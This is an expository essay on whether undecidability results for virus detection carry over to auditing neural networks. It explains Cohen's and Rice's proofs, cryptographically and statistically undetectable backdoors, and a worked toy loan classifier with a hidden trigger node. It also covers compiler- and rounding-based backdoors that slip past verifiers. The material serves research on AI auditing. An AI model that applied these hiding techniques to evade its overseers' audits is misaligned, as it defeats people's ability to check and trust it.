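# Do undecidability results for malware detection carry over to auditing neural networks?

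## What do virus detection and neural network audits each ask?

An undecidability result is a proof that no algorithm can answer a given yes-or-no question correctly in every instance, however long it runs. Fred Cohen proved one in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), showing that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program by examining the program's text. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that the maker of a neural network can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the network will find. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs prepared by someone with a secret. These newer theorems answer different questions from Cohen's and rest on different assumptions, though they sound similar.

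Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that a few laboratories train the models everyone else relies on, so most users receive weights they did not help produce. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside supplier. The supplier could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

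### The two questions

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans defines virus detection as a problem whose input is a description of a program. The output should be True if running the program can infect other files, and False otherwise. Here, to infect means to copy one's own code into another program. A perfect detector would have to finish on every program and always be right. Evans chooses infection, a narrow behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as malicious. For example, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages may be malware, or it may be an ad blocker doing what the machine's owner wants.

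An auditor of a neural network receives a long list of numbers instead of a program text, and wants to know whether the network misbehaves on some input as its maker intended. "Misbehaves" again needs a precise stand-in, such as "approves a loan that the applicant's income does not cover". A misbehaving input does not by itself show intent, because networks that nobody has tampered with also go wrong on some inputs. Researchers routinely find adversarial examples for them, which are inputs with small changes that flip the output. The auditor therefore has to find out whether a misbehaving input exists, which is a fact about the network, and also whether somebody arranged for it and kept the means of producing such inputs at will, which is a fact about the network's history.

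### A network small enough to read

A feedforward network is made of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In slightly simplified notation from Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), node i has the value σ(Σⱼ cⱼᵢ yⱼ + bᵢ), where the y's are the values from the previous layer, the c's are weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. Much of the theory uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. Values only move forward through the layers, so an input of fixed size produces an output after a fixed number of steps. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterward.

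Here is the bank's loan classifier, cut down to three nodes. Its input is three yes-or-no values. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant's income covers the loan. The other two, x₂ and x₃, are the last two binary digits of the amount requested, which ought to make no difference. The nodes are:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

The bank approves the loan when the score y is at least 1.

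| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | y | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
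| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve | approve |

Node h₁ does the honest work. Node h₂ is the backdoor: it stays at zero unless both digits are 1. An applicant with too little income who asks for 10,000 gets a refusal, and the same applicant asking for 10,003 gets the money, because 10,003 ends in 11 when written in binary. Setting the two digits to 1 is the trigger, the change to an input that activates the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor more generally, as a pair of procedures. One trains the classifier and also outputs a secret key; the other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby input on which the classifier's answer flips. (The toy network is weaker than that, since its trigger only ever turns refusals into approvals.)

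Nobody could hide a trigger in a network this small, because eight test forms would reveal it. But suppose the form has 60 irrelevant yes-or-no fields in place of two digits, and the trigger is one particular way of filling them in. A single node can still detect it. The node has weight 1 on each field that must be "yes", weight −1 on each field that must be "no", and a bias that lets the sum rise above zero only when all 60 match. There are 2⁶⁰ ways to fill in the fields, about 10¹⁸, and trying a million of them a second would take more than 36,000 years. Yet anyone who can read the weights can work out the trigger from their signs.

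Whether the network ever approves a loan it should refuse is a semantic property, meaning it depends only on what the network computes, not on how it is written. Doubling the weight from x₁ into h₁ and halving the weight from h₁ into y changes the weights but none of the outputs, so a correct verdict on a semantic property must be the same for both versions. Whether some node has a bias of −1 is a property of the written form, and one can check it by reading the biases. Infection is also a semantic property. Cohen described a virus that inserts random statements between its own instructions each time it spreads, so its text keeps changing but it still infects programs.

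### What an auditor sees, and what a verdict is worth

In policy debates, the word "audit" has a broad meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The impossibility theorems concern a much narrower kind of audit, in which an auditor queries one trained model or inspects its weights to decide whether it has a stated property.

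An audit depends heavily on how much the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the architecture (which node feeds which) and all the weights. An auditor with intermediate access, who sees the bank's raw score y as well as its decisions, gets a second clue from the three-node network, because the form (1, 1, 1) scores 2 and every other approved form scores 1. Definitions of white-box access vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data, whereas Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, put data, code and documentation under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access. In the cryptographic literature, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the power of the person looking for the backdoor, not of the person planting it.

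Auditors often get less access than they want. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the one outside investigation that followed a breach of Hugging Face's systems by autonomous OpenAI agents. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. The paper also cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. The experiment is some evidence that white-box access helps in practice, but it doesn't show whether that access helps against an adversary who has planned for it, which is the case the cryptographic theorems address.

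*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verification algorithm sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. For the property "this model has no backdoor", a sound auditor never passes a backdoored model and a complete auditor never refuses a clean one. Either is easy to achieve alone, since an auditor who refuses every model is sound and one who passes every model is complete. Ordinary testing, in which the auditor looks for a bad input and passes the model if none turns up, is complete because it never refuses a clean model, but it is not sound because the auditor may not try the bad input. In virus detection, a failure of soundness is called a false negative and a failure of completeness a false positive.

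### Degrees of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the number of steps needed to answer them grows with the length n of the instance. For a network, n is roughly the number of digits needed to write it down in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, as the field's current standard for feasibility. At n = 60, n³ is 216,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁸, the same figure as for the loan form with 60 fields.

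Five classes of question matter for audits. The examples imagine loan networks of any size, with yes-or-no inputs.

- P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, such as "does the network approve this particular form?"
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time; "does any form get a wrong approval?" is one, since the form itself is the proof.
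- co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short, checkable disproof, such as "is every approval correct?"
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᴾ, contains questions of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, some quickly checkable condition holds?", and "is there a way of filling in the irrelevant fields that wins approval whatever the income?" has that form.
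- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all four of the other classes.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete auditors.) Theorists widely believe that P is smaller than NP and that each step up the hierarchy adds harder problems, but nobody has proved either claim. A proof that an audit is NP-hard is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can perform it.

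These classes measure the worst case. *Complexity Theory* (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012) defines an algorithm's resource use at length n as the maximum over all instances of that length. A problem can therefore be hard in the worst case even if nearly every instance that arises in practice is easy. The loan network with its 60 fields is an easy instance for a white-box auditor, however hard the general problem is. Someone who wants to hide a backdoor needs a way to produce hard instances on demand, not just the knowledge that some exist. This is why cryptography relies on average-case hardness, which means that a problem is hard on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Wurm studies the worst case of backdoor detection and distinguishes it from average-case hardness. He notes that a problem high in the hierarchy may still have easy instances, and that proving one planted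 backdoor escapes detection does not determine how hard the worst case is.

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Impossibility in the strongest sense means that no algorithm exists. Cohen's result about viruses is of this type, so faster computers or more time would not change it. The result still allows for detectors that make mistakes. Evans points out that a detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but may be right about nearly all the programs it is given in practice.

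"Undetectable" can also mean that no fast algorithm can detect a backdoor, even though an auditor with unlimited time could do so by trying every input. The cryptographic theorems that began with Goldwasser and colleagues use this meaning. They measure a detector by its distinguishing advantage, which is the rate at which it flags backdoored models minus the rate at which it flags clean ones. A detector that flags 55 per cent of backdoored models and 50 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of five percentage points. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the models grow. This guarantee depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

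The remaining possibility is that the weights contain no evidence of a backdoor, so more time or skill in reading them would not help. Bogdanov and colleagues construct statistically undetectable backdoors, where the clean and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions limits how well any detector can tell them apart, even one that runs forever. If the distance is 0.01, no detector can flag backdoored models more than one percentage point more often than clean ones. The backdoored networks can still do harm. An exhaustive search would find the inputs that the dishonest trainer can exploit, but honestly trained networks of the same design contain such inputs too. Finding one shows that the network has a weakness, but not whether anybody planted it or holds the key.

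Evidence can also be missing from the weights because the bad behaviour enters later. A compiler translates a network into code that a machine can run, and the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack, ImpNet, in which a compromised compiler inserts an extra branch that does not depend on the weights. In the loan example, the bank would inspect a network without h₂, and the compiler would add h₂ afterwards. Szász and colleagues get a related effect using only the way computers round numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. An attacker can build a network so that such a discrepancy switches its behaviour. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic will correctly pass this network as a mathematical object, even though the version that runs on the bank's hardware behaves differently.

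## Why can no program detect every virus?

Cohen's proof shows how to take any proposed detector and write a program that the detector will classify wrongly.

### The contradictory program

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of Cohen's 1984 work, starts from a simple virus called V. The first line of V is the number 1234567, which marks a file as infected. When V runs, it picks program files at random until it finds one without the marker, and attaches a copy of itself to the front. It then does damage if a trigger condition holds, such as a certain date having passed. Finally, it runs the program it is attached to, so the user notices at most a slight delay.

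Now suppose someone offers a detector, D. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "yes" if the program is a virus and "no" if it isn't. Cohen rewrites the main routine of V to get a new program, CV, short for "contradictory virus". In outline, CV does this:

1. Run D on the text of CV.
2. If D returned "no", infect another file, and do damage if the trigger condition holds.
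3. Run the host program.

CV can carry out step 1 because it contains a copy of D as a subroutine and can read its own text, as any virus must in order to copy itself. Step 2 then makes D's answer wrong. If D returns "yes", CV skips the infection, so D has raised a false alarm. If D returns "no", CV infects a file, so D has missed a virus. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so for every detector there is a program of this kind that it misclassifies.

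The theorem also holds if D runs the suspect program instead of only reading it, because D would then never finish checking CV, which is also a failure. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, point out that such a detector would never get past step 1, because CV would call D, which would run CV, which would call D again. They conclude, however, that Cohen tacitly assumed a detector that only reads, and 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) also limits the proof to detectors of that kind.

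Cohen also made an argument about detection by behaviour, which is looser than the main proof. By his definition, a compiler is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, though a legitimate one. Only particular inputs cause this copying, so judging the behaviour exactly requires judging those inputs exactly, and the inputs are program texts. The argument suggests that nobody can draw an exact line between legitimate and illegitimate copying, but a system could still block a particular action, such as writing to a program file, when a program attempts it.

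The main proof has a gap as well, which Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, credit Franz Steinparz with noticing in 1991. Suppose D is itself a virus and infects files while it works. CV runs D in step 1, so CV infects files whatever happens in step 2, and D can correctly return "yes". The argument therefore rules out only perfect detectors that are not viruses. Nobody would want to install a detector that is a virus, but a theorem about all algorithms has to cover such detectors.

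In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (2004), Bergstra and Ponse deal with the gap by stating the missing assumption that their detector always halts and never performs a hazardous action itself. Cohen had already avoided the gap in 1989 with a different proof that starts from the halting problem.

### From viruses to any behaviour

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case, using an argument much like Cohen's. If some algorithm H could, then someone could write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". H would be wrong about that program whichever answer it returned.

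A reduction extends this result to viruses by showing that a perfect virus detector could be used to solve the halting problem. In a simplified version, for any program P and input w, we build a program Q that first runs P on w inside an emulator, where P cannot touch any real file, and then infects another program. Q reaches the infection only if P stops on w. Checking Q with a perfect virus detector would therefore determine whether P stops on w, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in general. Steinparz's objection does not apply here because Q does not contain the detector.

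Cohen's 1989 paper also gave a stricter definition, which Spinellis restates in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003). The definition uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A virus is a sequence of symbols that, whenever the machine processes it, makes the machine write a sequence from the same family elsewhere on the tape. Whether a sequence is a virus depends on the machine. On some machines every sequence is a virus, and on others none is.

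Thimbleby and colleagues also object that the infection routine in Cohen's original program plays no part in the proof. If the routine is replaced with any other instruction, such as setting a variable to zero, and D is supposed to detect that instead, the same contradiction follows. They conclude that Cohen had not really proved anything about viruses. This can also be read as a sign that the result is much more general. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states the general version precisely.

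Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is trivial if all programs have it or if none do. The proof takes the reduction above and replaces infection with an arbitrary property:

1. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that E lacks the property. (If E has it, use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.)
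2. The property is non-trivial, so some program G has it.
3. For any P and w, build a program Q that takes an input x, runs P on w, throws away the result, and then runs G on x.
4. If P stops on w, Q computes exactly what G computes, so Q has the property. If P never stops, Q never gets to G and behaves exactly like E, so Q lacks it.
5. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

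The US National Security Agency document *Computer Virus Infections* applies Rice's theorem to viruses, arguing that being infected is a non-trivial property and so would seem to be undecidable. Similarly, if a supplier may write a bank's loan classifier as any program at all, no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it ever approves an applicant whose income is too low. Claims that AI safety is undecidable usually start from Rice's theorem.

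Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, though. A simple scan can check whether a program's text contains the line 1234567, and running a program on a given input for a million steps shows whether it stops within that many steps.

The same obstacle applies to other tasks in malware analysis, such as finding behaviour that appears only under some trigger condition. Such behaviour is the closest counterpart in ordinary software to a backdoor in a neural network. Brumley and colleagues observed in 2008, in a passage quoted by Selçuk and colleagues, that the condition could be anything that halts the program. For example, if a program runs P on w and then wipes the disk, determining whether it can ever wipe the disk requires determining whether P halts on w.

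Cohen also showed that no program can reliably tell whether two versions of a mutating virus are equivalent. His example is a virus with two versions that differ in only one line. In both, that line runs the supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

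### One virus that defeats every exact detector

In Cohen's proof, each detector fails on a program made specially for it. A second detector might classify that program correctly but fail on another. This leaves open whether, for each virus, someone could write a detector that always identifies it correctly. Chess and White proved in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Virus Bulletin Conference, 2000) that no such detector exists for some viruses.

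They define a virus as a set of programs rather than a single program. In a viral set, every member eventually produces every other member, directly or through intermediate copies, and no other program could be added without breaking that rule. A virus that copies itself exactly is a set with one member, while a polymorphic virus, whose code changes as it spreads, is a larger set.

Their example, W, has a fixed frame and a replaceable test subroutine, which the frame runs on the program's own text. If the test returns "true", the program exits. Otherwise it writes out a copy of itself with a random program in place of the test subroutine, then exits. One member of the set has a test subroutine that always returns "false", so it always spreads.

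Take any algorithm C that is claimed to detect W. Since the replacement is random, one possible copy has C itself as its test subroutine. If C returns "true" on that copy, the copy exits without spreading, so it is not a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", the copy spreads, and its descendants can include the original version, because the random replacement may be the subroutine that always returns "false". The copy is therefore a member of W that C has missed.

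Even an analyst who has a copy of W and understands it completely cannot write an error-free detector for it. Chess and White also considered a more forgiving standard, under which a detector for W may return any result on programs infected with some other virus. This "loose" detection is also impossible for W, because the program that the detector gets wrong is either an instance of W or not a virus at all.

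Some definitions of an algorithm do not allow random choices, so the paper's appendix gives a version of the virus that counts instead. Each copy carries a serial number, and a fixed list that includes every possible algorithm assigns a program to each number. Each copy spreads twice, producing one offspring with the next serial number and another whose test subroutine is the program assigned to the current number. Every candidate detector therefore eventually becomes a test subroutine, provided the serial number can grow without limit.

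Cohen's remark that any particular virus can be detected by some particular scheme is compatible with Chess and White's result if the scheme is allowed false alarms. His example, which stops V, was a replacement for the system's "run" command that refuses any program whose first line is 1234567. Similarly, a scanner that flags everything with W's frame, whatever the test subroutine contains, catches every copy of W. It also flags copies that would have exited without spreading, but Chess and White note that no user would object to that. In the terms used for audits, this scanner is sound but not complete.

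### What the proofs need

Together, the proofs rely on these conditions:

- The detector has to handle arbitrary programs, including ones that contain other programs as parts.
- The programs have no limit on their running time or memory.
- In Cohen's 1984 argument and in Chess and White's, the suspect program can run the detector on itself.
- The detector must always give an answer and never give a wrong one.

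Bergstra and Ponse add the condition that some programs are safe and others are not, which is the same as the non-triviality condition in Rice's theorem. If all code were malicious, a detector that always returned "yes" would be perfect.

Dropping the first condition can make exact detection possible. Bergstra and Ponse consider programs whose behaviour has a finite number of states. In each state the program stops, hangs, or performs an action and moves to one of two states depending on the reply. A checker can determine whether such a program can ever perform a forbidden action by following the transitions from the starting state and checking each state they lead to. The work grows in proportion to the number of states.

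They also change the question. Their test has the form "if P is safe, run P; otherwise run Q", so the verdict concerns only P, whereas in Cohen's program the verdict decides how the tested program itself will behave. The test still works if the program gets a stack, which is memory it can use only from the top. The question becomes undecidable again if the program gets a Turing machine's unlimited tape. It also becomes undecidable if an endless loop counts as a hazard, because a program could start over if the test finds it safe and stop if the test finds it unsafe.

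Cohen describes an even more restricted system that can only display a file. Nothing can infect it, because no program on it can modify anything. He thought such a system might suit a mail service, but not people who need to write software.

### Limiting time and memory

Real computers have finite memory, so the second condition is never literally true. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶. If it receives no outside input and runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The halting problem for this machine is therefore decidable, but waiting for a repeat could take far longer than the age of the universe. Thimbleby and colleagues point out that one could in principle list and classify every program for a small enough machine, so a theory of real viruses must account for how long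 classification takes.

Spinellis measured that difficulty for a known virus of limited length. If the virus never changes, detection is easy, because a standard search algorithm finds a pattern of length M in a program of length N in at most N + M steps. If the virus mutates, the problem can become NP-complete, which Spinellis proved by a reduction from satisfiability. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values.

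His virus has three parts: a replication function f, a flag s that starts as false, and a counter c that starts at 0. Each generation reads the binary digits of c as values for the variables and evaluates the formula. If the result is true, it sets s to true, and s stays true from then on. Then c goes up by one, until it reaches 2ᴺ, where N is the number of variables. Spinellis works through the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", which has two variables and so takes four generations:

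| Generation | c at start | x₁ | x₀ | Formula | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | 3 | true | true | false | true |

The virus ends as (f, true, 4). Suppose a detector is given the starting version, (f, false, 0), and must decide whether (f, true, 4) is one of its mutations. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A detector that always answered such questions correctly in polynomial time would therefore also solve satisfiability in polynomial time, and satisfiability is NP-complete. A "yes" also has a short proof, the values that make the formula true (here x₀ false and x₁ true), so identifying mutations of this kind of virus is also in NP.

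Spinellis also wrote the virus as a working C program. It writes a new copy of its own source code with the next set of variable values and then compiles the copy. With two variables, anyone can check all four generations by hand, but each additional variable doubles the number of generations.

Selçuk and colleagues list two more malware problems that become NP-complete under similar limits: deciding whether one given program is a mutated variant of another, and deciding whether a program unpacks hidden code and runs it within a set time. These are also worst-case results.

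### Keeping the detector away from the attacker

Keeping a detector secret can make evasion harder, but it cannot make the detector perfect. An attacker who knows that the scanner looks for the line 1234567 can change it to 123456 and get past, while one who doesn't know has to guess. Secrecy is also an obvious defence against Cohen's contradictory program, which includes a copy of the detector. But the reduction from the halting problem uses programs that do not contain the detector, and some of them will defeat it even if nobody outside has ever seen it.

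Sometimes a virus must itself recognise other programs. Cohen describes Ken Thompson's design for a corrupted compiler, which recognises when it is compiling the system's login program and inserts a secret way in for its author. It also recognises and corrupts new versions of the compiler. As a defence, Cohen suggests writing a login program and a compiler so different from the originals that the corrupted compiler cannot recognise them in the time it has. Recognising an equivalent program is undecidable in general, which helps the defender here.

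### Accepting some errors

Antivirus software gives up the fourth condition. In 1984 Cohen suggested accepting false alarms, and even some missed viruses, in exchange for catching a large number. Spinellis describes a detector for his own virus, whose detection is NP-complete, that flags every program with the right frame, whatever its flag and counter. It runs in linear time, and its only mistake is to flag harmless programs with that frame, which hardly anyone would have on their computer.

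Chess and White similarly consider detection acceptable if a scanner catches every viable copy of a virus, and preferably some minor variants, while flagging very few of the innocent programs that people actually have. They wanted a formal definition of this standard, and three years later Spinellis was still asking how to formalise it. He also worried that viruses might mutate so much that any pattern they had in common would be too short to be useful. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains every possible four-byte sequence. This estimate is reasonable, since there are about 4.3 billion such sequences and each would appear about four times in 18 billion random bytes.

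Researchers built useful tools within these limits in the 2000s, and Selçuk and colleagues report results for three of them. In 2005 Christodorescu and colleagues tested a tool that compares a program with hand-written templates of malicious behaviour, such as a decryption loop or mass mailing, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". They tested it on seven variants each of the email worms Netsky, Bagle and Sober. It detected all 14 Netsky and Bagle variants but none of the seven Sober variants, because the prototype could not match calls to a Visual Basic library. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless programs, clearing 97.78 per cent and failing to disassemble the other 2.22 per cent.

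A year later Royal and colleagues built PolyUnpack, which looks for code that a program hides as data and unpacks as it runs. The tool lists the instructions visible in the file, then runs the program one instruction at a time and checks for sequences that are not on the list. It found many samples that a popular signature-based tool missed.

Brumley and colleagues built MineSweeper to find trigger-based behaviour, a problem they had described as undecidable. It explores different paths through a program and records the condition an input must meet to follow each one. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the condition. In tests on real malware with hidden triggers, MineSweeper found the trigger and the behaviour every time, taking between 2 and 28 minutes.

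MineSweeper's success doesn't contradict the theorem, since the tool isn't guaranteed to find every trigger. Its solver handles problems closely related to satisfiability, so the test is also some evidence that the conditions in real malware of that period were far from the worst case. But the people who wrote that malware had no reason to prepare for MineSweeper in particular. An attacker who knew about it could have made the trigger depend on a computation that no solver of the time could analyze.

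## Does the proof apply to a trained network?

Cohen's contradictory program has no limit on its running time and has room for a complete detector inside it. A trained feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size and then stops, so its behaviour is always decidable. But undecidability can return in the larger systems that engineers build around networks.

### Checking every input

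A network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, with 256 possible grey levels for each of the 784 pixels, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. An auditor can answer any question about what the network computes by running it on every possible image and comparing the outputs. Each run stops and the number of images is finite, so the auditor always reaches the right answer.

The same procedure works for every feedforward network that takes digital inputs of a fixed size. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) counts 2ᴸ possible inputs for a network that reads L bits. By checking them all, an auditor can find out whether any input produces a given output, or whether two networks always agree. The second question is undecidable for programs in general, as Cohen's virus with two versions showed. The auditor still cannot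 find out whether somebody planted a weakness on purpose.

In practice, nobody could test every possible image. A computer that had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Whether a cleverer exact method could be fast enough is a question for complexity theory.

Checking a network on every input takes much more time than running it once, but not much more memory. This undercuts Melo and colleagues' argument that auditing any finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would itself need a still bigger one to audit it, and so on without end. The auditor of the image classifier needs only enough memory for the network, the working space for one run, and a counter that tracks which image comes next, which fits in 784 bytes. The auditor is a short loop that a programmer can prove correct directly, so nobody has to audit it in the same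 way.

### A network that contains its own auditor

To repeat Cohen's argument, an attacker would have to build a network N that runs an auditor D on N's own weights and then does the opposite of what D predicts. This is impossible if D works by checking every input, because D runs N once for each of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, and one run of N cannot contain all those runs.

Even if an auditor D is fast, a network N cannot imitate it step by step when D reads all of N's weights. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) cites Savage's 1972 theorem that an algorithm taking t steps can become a circuit with roughly t² gates, and a network can imitate a circuit. But if N has a million weights and D reads all of them, D takes at least a million steps. To imitate them one by one, N needs at least a million nodes. A node that combines two values has two incoming weights, so N would need two million weights. Enlarging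 N doesn't help the attacker, because D would have to read the added weights too.

This obstacle disappears if the network uses the same weights many times in one run, as image-processing networks and language models do. Such a network performs far more operations than it has weights, so it may be able to run a quick auditor on itself. A size-bounded version of Cohen's argument still works here. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves it for a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run small programs written by an AI assistant. Each program can run for at most T steps. If the gatekeeper's checker always took far fewer than T steps, a program could run the checker on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of the verdict, as Cohen's program does. Any checker that is always right must therefore take about T steps on some program.

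This limit is weak for a trained network because T is the length of a single run. Pérez-Acle's safety rule concerns only what a program does on one particular input, and an auditor can find that out by running the program once. The theorem shows that no perfect checker can be much quicker than that. A serious audit runs a model thousands of times, so it takes far longer than the model could spend imitating it. The limit matters mainly for very quick scans that an attacker can copy. The theorem doesn't settle how long it would take to check all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to contradict the checker, and describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical".

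### Programs that always stop

Checking every input works for the image classifier because each run ends and because there are only finitely many images. The first condition is not enough without the second, as a small example shows. Let M be any Turing machine, started on an empty tape. Build a program W that takes a whole number n and does this:

1. Simulate M for n steps.
2. If M has stopped by then, misbehave.
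3. Otherwise, print "OK" and stop.

W stops on every number it receives. If M stops after five steps, W behaves well on 0 through 4 and misbehaves on 5 and every larger number. If M never stops, W never misbehaves. An auditor that could tell, for every M, whether W ever misbehaves would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Testing 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually find a bad input if one existed, but otherwise the search would never end.

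The main proposal of Melo and colleagues is to design AI systems that always halt. They state that if halting is decidable for a system, then its other non-trivial properties are decidable too, including alignment, by which they mean that every output passes a given test. W is a counterexample to this claim. Their proof that alignment is decidable for feedforward networks relies on the fixed size of the inputs as well as on halting. A fixed input size alone is not enough either, since a program with only one possible input may still run forever.

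Melo and colleagues also suggest a stricter version of the proposal that does work, in which a global counter forces a system to stop after a set number of steps. A program that stops within k steps can read at most k symbols of its input, so it behaves the same way on any two inputs that start with the same k symbols. That leaves finitely many cases to check. This argument doesn't apply to W because its running time grows with n.

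Guaranteed halting is also useful for filtering outputs. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that applies the test to each output before releasing it and substitutes a harmless one if the output fails. This would work on W, even though no general audit of such programs is possible, because W always produces an output to test. It would not work on a program that ran forever without producing anything. Someone must also be able to write the test, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

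### Recurrent networks with unlimited precision

A recurrent network feeds some of its values back into itself, so it can run for any number of steps. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, sketch the proof's central trick of storing a stack of binary digits in the value of one node.

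The network writes the stack as a fraction in base 4, using the digit 3 for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0. The stack 100110, with its top on the left, becomes 0.311331 in base 4, or about 0.843 in decimal. The activation function σ leaves values between 0 and 1 alone, turns negative values into 0 and turns values above 1 into 1. If x is the stored value, the basic operations are simple arithmetic:

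- To read the top digit, compute σ(4x − 2). Here 4 × 0.843 − 2 is about 1.37, so the result is 1.
- To remove a 1 from the top, compute 4x − 3. The result is about 0.372, which is 0.11331 in base 4 and stands for 00110.
- To put a 1 on top, compute x/4 + 3/4.

Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the current position and the other holding the rest. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the number of hidden nodes a network needs for this construction grows only in proportion to the size of the machine. Deciding whether such a network will ever produce a certain output can therefore be equivalent to deciding whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts.

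The construction depends on unlimited precision. Each digit on the stack takes two binary digits of x, and a single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so on ordinary hardware the stack can hold about 12 digits before rounding destroys the bottom digits. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that, with finite precision and a constant amount of work per input symbol, a simple type of recurrent network can recognise only regular languages. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. An auditor can find out whether such a machine ever misbehaves by following its transitions from the starting state, as Bergstra and Ponse's checker does for simple programs.

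*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) relies on a similar idealisation. It proves that no general procedure can find the smallest set of changes that would give a circuit a desired behaviour, but its definition lets each node store a symbol from an infinite set of real numbers.

### Transformers and long inputs

Current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, a step called attention combines information from other positions. Many transformers then generate tokens one at a time, adding each to the sequence before producing the next.

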